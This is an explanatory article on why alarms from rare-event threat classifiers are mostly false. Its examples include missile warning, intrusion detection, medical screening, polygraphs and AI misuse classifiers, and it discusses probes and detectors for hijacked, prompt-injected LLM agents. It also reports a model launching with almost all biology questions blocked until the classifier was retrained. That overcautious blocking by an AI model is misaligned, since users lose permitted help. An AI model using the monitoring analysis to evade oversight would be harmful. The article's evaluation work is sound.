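# How AI threat classifiers should report alarms when true events are almost never seen

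## What an alarm is worth when the event is rare

A threat classifier scores data for signs of a harmful event and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Air forces use threat classifiers to watch for missile launches, network administrators use them to catch intruders, and companies that sell access to AI models use them to find customers who want help with a weapon or a break-in. Such events are rare, and some have never happened. Because harmless cases vastly outnumber real events, most alarms from a very accurate classifier may be false, even if it mistakes only a tiny fraction of harmless cases for threats.

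An event's base rate is how often it occurs among the cases, or during the period, that the classifier monitors. Ignoring it is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes doctors who make this mistake when asked what share of patients with a positive result are sick, giving instead the share of sick patients who test positive.

### From a score to an alarm

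The US missile warning system starts with infrared satellites. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, which the system compares with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars look for the missile itself some minutes later. Other things on the Earth's surface and in the atmosphere give off similar heat, so the system needs a threshold, which is the score or probability above which an alarm goes off or someone takes an action. If the threshold is too high, the system misses a launch, and if it is too low, officers get more detections than they can handle. The two senators, who had investigated a run of false alerts for the Armed Services Committee, called this balance "a continuing problem".

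By their count, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Officers escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, four times. The causes were a falling rocket body, simulated attack data that entered the live computer by mistake, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. The load has not shrunk since. The defense news outlet C4ISRNET reports that US Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month, and that Northrop Grumman has been developing a machine-learning filter to remove the false ones.

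In computer security, intrusion detection systems analyze audit records, the log entries a computer creates as people use it. These systems either search for signatures of known attacks or flag activity that is unusual for a given user.

AI companies run classifiers over conversations with their models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, a small network that takes a large language model's internal activations as input. The probe gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a harm score between 0 and 1, and flags the session the first time a score exceeds the alert threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in its test data. OpenAI uses classifiers and other automated tools to look for signs of violence and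 threats, then assesses the accounts and conversations they flag.

A company can quickly see the drawbacks of a loose threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a model that launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin around questions that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each block sent the user to a weaker model. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and moved the boundary, these switches fell by about 85%.

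### The vocabulary, on ten thousand essays

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 student essays, of which an AI wrote 100, so the base rate is 1%. A detector flags 95 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of real events that set off the alarm, is 95%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 essays that people wrote, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, is 5%. An AI wrote 95 of the 590 flagged essays, which makes the detector's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, about 16%. Machine-learning papers call this precision.

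Before the detector ran, the probability that a given essay came from an AI was 1%. This probability, before the alarm is taken into account, is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior, here 16%. If the alarm is the only evidence about a case, the posterior equals the PPV. Further evidence can raise or lower the posterior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the event is real, divided by its probability if the event is not. For this detector's flag, it is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. If an AI had written half the essays, the same flag with the same likelihood ratio would have had a PPV of 95%.

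Many detectors print a score such as "98% AI-generated", which most readers take for a posterior probability, though it may not be one. In October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, signaled a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the cause was the rising moon, whose radar echo nobody had considered when designing the system.

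A score should be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the cases marked 30% should turn out to be real. Discrimination is how well the scores separate real events from harmless cases. A program that marked every one of the 10,000 essays "1%" would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all. Rescaling the scores can repair calibration, but *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves that a rescaling that keeps them in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged.

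On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) randomly inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and false warnings appeared at both the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. This was a common-cause fault, a single failure that makes several supposedly independent checks wrong together. Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognized the warnings as false within minutes, because the direct feeds from the satellites and radars were empty, the command posts had different numbers on their screens, and the supposed launches didn't follow the sequence of a plausible attack. Judging the sequence was a structural plausibility check, which tests whether a detected event has the size, timing, targets and context of a real one. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov relied partly on such a check when he dismissed a satellite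 warning in 1983.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The step from prior to posterior follows a rule that takes three lines to derive. Write E for the event and A for the alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event once the alarm has gone off:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / P(A)

The same rule gives the probability that there is no event:

P(no E | A) = P(A | no E) × P(no E) / P(A)

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(A), the overall probability of an alarm:

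P(E | A) / P(no E | A) = (P(E) / P(no E)) × (P(A | E) / P(A | no E))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. For the essays, the posterior odds are 1/99 × 19 = 0.192, and the probability is 0.192/1.192 = 16%, the same figure that came from counting.

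Pollanen turns the rule around to ask how strong an alarm must be to deserve a given degree of trust. With base rate π and likelihood ratio LR,

PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

and so a PPV of at least α requires

LR ≥ (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π)

The table gives the likelihood ratios that this inequality demands. The last row extends Pollanen's figures by the same formula.

| Base rate | LR for a PPV of 25% | for 50% | for 75% | for 90% |
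|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 | 291 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,333 | 9,999 | 29,997 | 89,991 |

At a base rate of 1%, an alarm must be 99 times as likely in a real case as in a harmless one to be right half the time. Each further tenfold drop in the base rate raises that ratio about tenfold. This is true of any yes-or-no alarm, whether a neural network or a person raises it.

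Pollanen examines the tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offense if released before trial. These tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6, and 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony in that period. One tool, COMPAS, had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 in data from Broward County, Florida. Its PPV was 47% there, where the measured outcome had a base rate of 17.3%, but would be 12% at a base rate of 3%. Nuclear attacks are far rarer than violent re-arrests, so an alarm for them with the same likelihood ratio would have a much lower PPV.

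### One false alarm a year

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a missile attack is 1% a year, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. Over a thousand years, we would expect 10 attacks, 9.9 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of alarms would be real.

A warning officer wants to know whether an attack is under way now, so a ten-minute window is a more useful unit than a year. A year has 52,560 such windows, so the prior for any one of them is 0.01 divided by 52,560, or about 2 in 10 million. The false positive rate is 1 in 52,560, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 0.99 × 52,560, or about 52,000. This is strong evidence, but multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of only 0.0099, or about 1%. The result is the same as for the full year because using shorter windows divides the prior and the false positive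 rate by the same number, which cancels out.

The prior and the likelihood ratio must cover the same length of time. An analyst who multiplies the yearly prior of 1% by the ten-minute likelihood ratio of 52,000 gets odds of about 525 to 1 and reports an attack with 99.8% confidence. Both inputs are correct, but the reported probability is about a hundred times too high. Reaching 99.9% from the ten-minute prior of 2 in 10 million would take a likelihood ratio of about 5 billion.

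In this example, reducing false alarms improves the PPV far more than raising sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity from 0.99 to 1 moves the PPV from 0.98% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms nearly doubles it. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could raise only about one false alarm per century. False alarms were far more frequent in 1979 and 1980. On the same assumed 1% prior, each of the four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months would have had about a 0.4% chance of concerning a real attack, and each of the 147 evaluations about 1 chance in 10,000.

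The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of attack about fifty-thousandfold, and a 1% chance that a nuclear attack is in progress is a good reason to check every other sensor immediately. During the alerts of June 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines, then told them to shut down again minutes later. A step that easy to reverse can make sense at 1%, but a missile launch cannot. The 1% figure depends directly on the assumed yearly chance of attack. If that chance were 10%, the same alarm would be real about 9% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, the alarm would be real about once in a thousand times.

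### Axelsson's calculation for computer intrusion

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the standard statement of the problem in security engineering. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer with other duties. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Attackers try to break in once or twice a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records.

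Two intrusions a day thus touch 20 records in a million, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records by tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and the same base rate. Bayes' rule then supplies the PPV for any pair of sensitivity and false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 1.0 | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
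| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Axelsson picks out three of these cells. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 has a PPV of about two-thirds. (The first version of the paper, from 1999, misprints this as "0.66%" instead of 66%.) If the same detector catches only 70% of intrusions, its PPV is 58%. At one false flag per 1,000 events, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson thinks that at that point nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

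PPV changes little across a row of the table, where sensitivity varies, and a great deal down a column, where the false positive rate varies. At a given base rate, PPV depends on the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the ratio. The false positive rate can keep falling, and each tenfold cut multiplies the ratio by ten. A site that wants half its alarms to be real needs a false positive rate roughly no higher than the base rate, however sensitive its detector is. In practice a stricter threshold lowers both quantities, but a detector can lose much of its sensitivity and still have a higher PPV if its false positive rate falls by a larger factor. It will then miss more real attacks, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

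The least well-supported assumption is how many false alarms an officer will tolerate. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. When the detector raises no alarm, it is almost always right, because nearly every event in this setting is harmless.

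Axelsson then compared the required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US defense research agency DARPA. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the background traffic varied too little to trigger the false alarms a real network would.

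The model treats every intrusion as a brief event, though Axelsson concedes that someone using a stolen account over weeks would leave far more traces. Designers partly choose what counts as one case, and a good choice can make alarms more reliable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defenses against impersonation and fraud, recommends checking only at high-value decision points, such as a large transfer, because attacks make up a larger share of activity at those points than of all traffic.

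### Accuracy and the ROC curve

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly. If 1% of cases are real, a program that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate and detects nothing, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. In the more extreme missile example, a system with one false alarm a year labels about 99.998% of its ten-minute windows correctly. A switched-off system would score 99.99998%, since it is wrong only during an attack. Accuracy therefore ranks the switched-off system higher, with an error rate about a hundred times lower.

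Researchers who know this usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It is a fair measure of discrimination, but it does not account for the base rate. Pollanen gives the approximate PPV of a tool with an AUC of 0.70 as 70% when half the cases are real, 25% when 10% are, and 10% when 3% are.

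The area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Axelsson's site can use only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and two classifiers with the same area may perform very differently there. Suppose two classifiers each have an area of 0.99. The first scores 98% of real events above every harmless case and ranks the other 2% at random, so its threshold can be set where every alarm is real. The second places all real events among the top-scoring 2% of harmless cases but ranks them at random within that group, so its likelihood ratio never exceeds 50. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 1 in 2,000 of its alarms would be real.

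Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the gap on actual detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in text that the agent will read. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, its PPV was 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% of sessions did, its PPV fell to 0.4%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. At 45%, a share typical of several of those test sets, the same detector would have a PPV of about 77%.

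The PPV also depends on which harmless cases are counted. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues found a PPV of 11.7% when they counted only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% when they counted only harmless sessions that resemble attacks. A published false positive rate can therefore mislead in either direction. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of their cyber probe on deliberately difficult harmless sessions. Taken at face value, its 93.1% detection rate and 5% false positive rate give a likelihood ratio of about 19, so if one session in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 alarm in 540 would be real. Ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases, so the true share is probably higher, though how much higher depends on the service.

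It is easier to err in the other direction, because a test with few harmless cases can easily produce no false alarms. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and reported a 94.8% detection rate, zero false positives and 96.2% accuracy on synthetic prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The three percentages are consistent only if roughly a quarter of the prompts, some 80, were harmless. Even if the true false positive rate were 3.7%, a test with 80 harmless prompts would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, a false positive rate of 3.7% would mean that about 1 alarm in 4,000 was real, while a rate of 1 in a million would mean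 that about nine in ten were. The 80 harmless prompts are too few to distinguish between those two rates. On live traffic, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, a kind of gray area that Anthropic says synthetic data captures poorly.

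## What screening tests show about false alarms

Medicine has far better data on false alarms than a test with 80 harmless prompts. A national screening program gives the same test to tens of thousands of people, examines everyone the test flags, and uses cancer registries to find the cases it missed, so researchers can count every quantity in Bayes' rule. Hospitals, suicide researchers, courts and the US nuclear weapons laboratories also screen people for rare outcomes, but with weaker tests and poorer records of who was really a case.

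### Mammography with an AI reader

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the images themselves. In both groups, radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

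Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 1,110 recalls and 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group, and 1,027 recalls and 262 cancers among the 52,872 controls. The share of recalls that turned out to be cancer (the positive predictive value) was 30.5% with AI and 25.5% without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings.

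Sensitivity takes longer to measure because missed cancers take time to appear. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The AI group had about 420 cancers in total, detected and missed, which is a base rate of 0.8%. The likelihood ratio of a recall is about 55. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 0.008 gives odds of 0.44, or the 30.5% probability that the trial measured.

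The control group had only about 355 known cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had nearly equal numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is more likely that the AI group's radiologists detected tumors that would otherwise have been found after the two years, or never. Such tumors raise the measured sensitivity whether or not finding them helps the patient. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

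Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. These figures are much lower than the Swedish ones, partly because they describe a single reader and partly because a longer follow-up counts more late-appearing cancers as missed. The detection rate implies a base rate of about 1.7% over the 39 months. With a false positive rate of 5.7%, about 14% of the system's flags would be actual cancers.

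### What the second look adds

MASAI's 30.5% is the result of the whole procedure, in which the program's score was only the first step. The program gave its top score to 3,800 women. Even if all 420 known cancers had been among them, the PPV of that score would have been only 11%. Radiologists discarded most of these flags. They took 2,023 examinations to consensus meetings, where two radiologists decided together. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the program had placed in an extra-high-risk group, although they were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. Pathologists made the final diagnosis for the recalled women by examining tissue from a biopsy or an operation.

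| Stage in the AI group | Women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 53,043 | 0.8% |
| Top score from the program | 3,800 | at most 11% |
| Recalled by radiologists | 1,110 | 30.5% |
| Cancer confirmed from tissue | 338 | 100%, by definition |

Radiologists could recall anyone, and they recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, so the recalled women are not simply a subset of the top scorers.

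A single test would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,400 to go from a base rate of 0.8% to a PPV of 95%. After a recall with a likelihood ratio of 55, the next test needs a ratio of only about 43. The two ratios can be multiplied only if the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's, which is often hard to ensure when several sensors monitor for the same attack. Testing in stages also limits the harm, because only about 2% of the women screened faced further tests.

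### Sepsis alarms and the unit of counting

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Researchers at the University of Michigan also found it less accurate than Epic had claimed. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. Changing the definition changes the base rate, the sensitivity and the PPV.

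Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. They set each threshold to catch 60% of cases. The new version's PPV ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

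The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient who scored 25 would have set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Atlanta. A lower base rate did not always mean a lower PPV. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a lower base rate than Michigan (1.8% against 4.1%), but its PPV was higher (20% against 13%) because its false positive rate was lower (4% against 17%).

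The 60% sensitivity is somewhat overstated. The new version gives no usable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there to about 42%.

The PPVs above count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate prediction about the next four hours, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have needed to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one real case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports similar figures from another validation, with a PPV of 14.5% per hospitalization and about 4% per score. Both figures are correct, but the lower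 one is closer to what nurses experience, because they see each alert, unless the hospital silences repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after each one.

### Suicide and violent re-arrest

Suicide is much rarer than sepsis, and the models that predict it have much lower PPVs. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review, covered 17 cohort studies with 64 models and more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models had an overall classification accuracy of at least 0.80, but for deaths by suicide, most had a PPV of 1% or less.

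Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, repeated the analysis with 53 newer studies and 35 million records. They rated only three of the studies at low risk of bias. The pooled cohort studies of suicide gave a sensitivity of 45%, a false positive rate of 5%, a likelihood ratio of 9.9, and a PPV of 6% at a base rate of 0.7% a year. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a likelihood ratio of 10 would give a PPV of 0.1%.

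An artificially balanced test set can greatly overstate a model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are correct. Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls, so 45% of its 218 participants were cases, and the model had a PPV of 83.5%. Coley's 2021 study followed 530,639 American outpatients, of whom 0.7% harmed themselves, and the PPV was 4%. The likelihood ratio was 6.2 in both studies, so the difference in PPV comes entirely from the share of cases in each.

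Spittal and colleagues also calculated that a shorter prediction window lowers PPV. Of patients who leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. A risk label with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a PPV of 58% over the year but only 30% over the four weeks. The missile alarm's PPV did not depend on the window, but a risk label's does because the label is assigned once, on discharge, and produces the same number of false positives however short the window is.

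Suicide prediction models can be useful even when their PPV is low. Spittal and colleagues discuss a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. They also cite a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17%, provided the false positive rate was 5%. They still recommend assessing and treating every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, because a high threshold directs care away from the more than half of eventual cases that the models miss. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a review that weighs critics' claim that these tools have no clinical value, also calls existing tools suboptimal.

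The pretrial violence tools that Pollanen examined in US courts have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, a PPV of 50% requires a ratio of 32, which is 5 to 16 times higher. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, does no better, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 for violent re-offending in a statewide validation. Unlike the mammography figures, the court figures may understate the true base rate, because judges detain the defendants they think most dangerous and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate to 6% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16.

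The false positive rate also differed by race. In the Broward County data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants as likely to be violent, against 4.9% of white defendants. Pollanen suggests that people in heavily policed neighborhoods collect more recorded risk factors, such as past arrests, even if they will never commit a violent offense. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish that policing was the cause. If the explanation is right, a tool's PPV can be lower for one group than for another even if both offend at the same rate.

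### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The US Department of Energy has used polygraph tests to look for spies among the staff of its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signals while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what such a program could achieve with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90. The Council considered 0.90 higher than research gave reason to expect from polygraph screening.

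If the threshold is set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 employees fail the test. Of these, 1,598 are loyal, so the PPV is 0.5%. If the threshold is set so that only 41 people fail, 2 of them are spies, for a PPV of 4.9%, and the other 8 spies pass. The Council concluded that neither option was acceptable and that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

These results are calculated from an assumed number of spies, and the evidence for the assumed accuracy is also weak. The Council found 57 usable studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the participants had little to lose. Only four used generic questions like those employees face in screening. Field studies often had no independent way to establish who was lying.

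The table compares the programs. The likelihood ratios for mammography, sepsis and the polygraph can be calculated from the other columns. The suicide row pools 12 estimates from cohort studies, so it has no single figure for the number screened.

| Test | Number screened | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with AI, MASAI | 53,043 | 0.8% | 80.5% | 1.5% | 55 | 30.5% |
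| Mammography without AI, MASAI | 52,872 | 0.7% | 73.8% | 1.5% | 51 | 25.5% |
| Epic sepsis model 2, Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Epic sepsis model 2, MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 15 | 20% |
| Suicide models, pooled | – | 0.7% | 45% | 5% | 9.9 | 6% |
| COMPAS, violent re-offending | 4,743 | 17.3% | 39.6% | 9.2% | 4.3 | 47% |
| Polygraph, loose threshold (calculated) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 16% | 5 | 0.5% |
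| Polygraph, strict threshold (calculated) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% | 51 | 4.9% |

COMPAS has the highest PPV despite having one of the lowest likelihood ratios, because the outcome it was tested on is common. The strict polygraph has the same likelihood ratio as two radiologists reading a mammogram, but its PPV is about a fifth of theirs because spies are rarer than breast cancer. The polygraph also misses 80% of spies.

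### From patients to attackers

The 95% confidence interval for MASAI's PPV is narrow, from 27.8% to 33.3%, because 338 recalls turned out to be cancer. At the 1% yearly chance of attack assumed earlier, a missile warning system would take about 34,000 years to raise 338 real alarms. The PPV of a nuclear attack warning therefore can't be measured in practice, and anyone who quotes one has calculated it from an assumed base rate, as the National Research Council did with its ten spies.

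Operators can measure the false positive rate as carefully as a hospital does, because they see harmless cases every day. If they assume the system catches every attack, they can use that rate to calculate the highest possible PPV at each assumed base rate. The comparison with medicine is closer for more frequent threats. A company that suffers several break-ins a month can investigate a sample of its alarms and measure the PPV directly. Its own figures will probably be more useful than a vendor's, given how much the sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals.

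Doctors can usually act on an alarm and still find out whether it was right. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a woman has cancer. But a judge who detains a flagged defendant will never learn whether the flag was correct, and neither will a company that closes the account of a customer who seemed to be planning an attack. Such false alarms can go unrecognized for years and may even look like successes.

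Unlike a tumor, a spy can prepare for a screening test. According to the National Research Council, people can consciously alter every signal that a polygraph measures, and in some laboratory conditions this appears to let liars pass. The Council worried most about serious adversaries, who have the motive and resources to train. Suppose training cut the share of spies caught at the loose threshold from 80% to 20%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25, and failing the test would then be almost no evidence that someone was a spy. The number of people who fail would drop only from 1,606 to 1,600, so the agency would have no sign that anything had changed. A threat classifier's sensitivity is best treated as an upper limit if it was measured on people who were not trying to evade detection.

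Adaptation can also help the defender. The Council thought that polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, largely because people believe it works. Successful deterrence, which has no equivalent in medical screening, lowers the base rate and with it the PPV, so a low PPV alone cannot show that a security program is failing.

Medicine seldom uses an imperfect test to screen for very rare conditions. When it does, according to the Council, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the Council advised that a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never by itself to action against an employee. The same rule applies to threat classifiers if there is time for a second check. Breast screening allows time for a consensus meeting and a biopsy. The new sepsis model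 gave a median warning of 2 to 10 hours, depending on the health system. An officer watching for missiles has minutes, enough to check other sensors that are already running but not to begin an investigation.

Each woman in a screening program has her own X-rays, so one misread image is usually little evidence that the next will be misread too. A warning system watches a single sky, and one cause, such as a rising moon or a faulty chip, can produce many false detections that seem to confirm one another. The closest equivalent in screening is a change that affects everyone's data at once. When Google's mammography system ran live at 12 British sites, its input differed from the past mammograms, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. They could detect the shift because the system processed 9,266 cases.

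Mammography also looks for one disease, while many threat systems search for any suspicious combination of signs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyzes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But the system accepts any 15, and an innocent person matches 5 on average, so the chance of reaching 15 by coincidence is about 1 in 4,400. In a city of a million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts. If one real attacker also lived there and matched enough indicators, a flagged person would have a 1 in 227 chance of being that attacker. By the same formula, doubling the indicators to 2,000 without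 raising the threshold would flag about 83,000 people. Collecting more data therefore makes such a system's alarms less reliable unless its designers also raise the threshold.

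## Setting the prior for an event almost never seen

A breast screening program can calculate its base rate from past cases, which an air force can't do for an attack that has never happened. The 1% yearly chance of a missile attack used so far was therefore an assumption. In a 2022 CNN commentary, Scoblic and Mandel note that good forecasters usually start from the base rate. That rate is zero for nuclear war, even though the risk is clearly higher.

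### What seventy quiet years show

Suppose a missile attack has been possible for 70 years and none has come. If the chance were p every year, the probability of 70 years without an attack would be (1 − p)^70. That is 0.06% if p is 10%, about 50% if p is 1%, and 93% if p is 0.1%. The 70 years without an attack therefore nearly rule out a yearly chance of 10%, but they can hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%.

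The rule of three turns a record of n quiet years into an upper bound on the annual probability p. The bound is the p at which n quiet years would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the left side is close to −np. So p is about 3/n, or 4.3% for 70 years. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gets 4.4% from 66 years without a general war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, get 8% from 37 years in which neither the US nor Russia launched because of a false alarm, but they concede that many readers will find 8% too high to be a useful check on a model. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 quiet years.

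The same rule applies when an AI company reads a random sample of conversations. If reviewers find no attempt to build a weapon in 30,000 of them, the upper bound on the rate is 1 in 10,000, so a service with 100 million conversations could still have 10,000 attempts. This also assumes that reviewers would recognize an attempt, which is less certain than noticing a nuclear attack because a careful customer's questions can look like homework.

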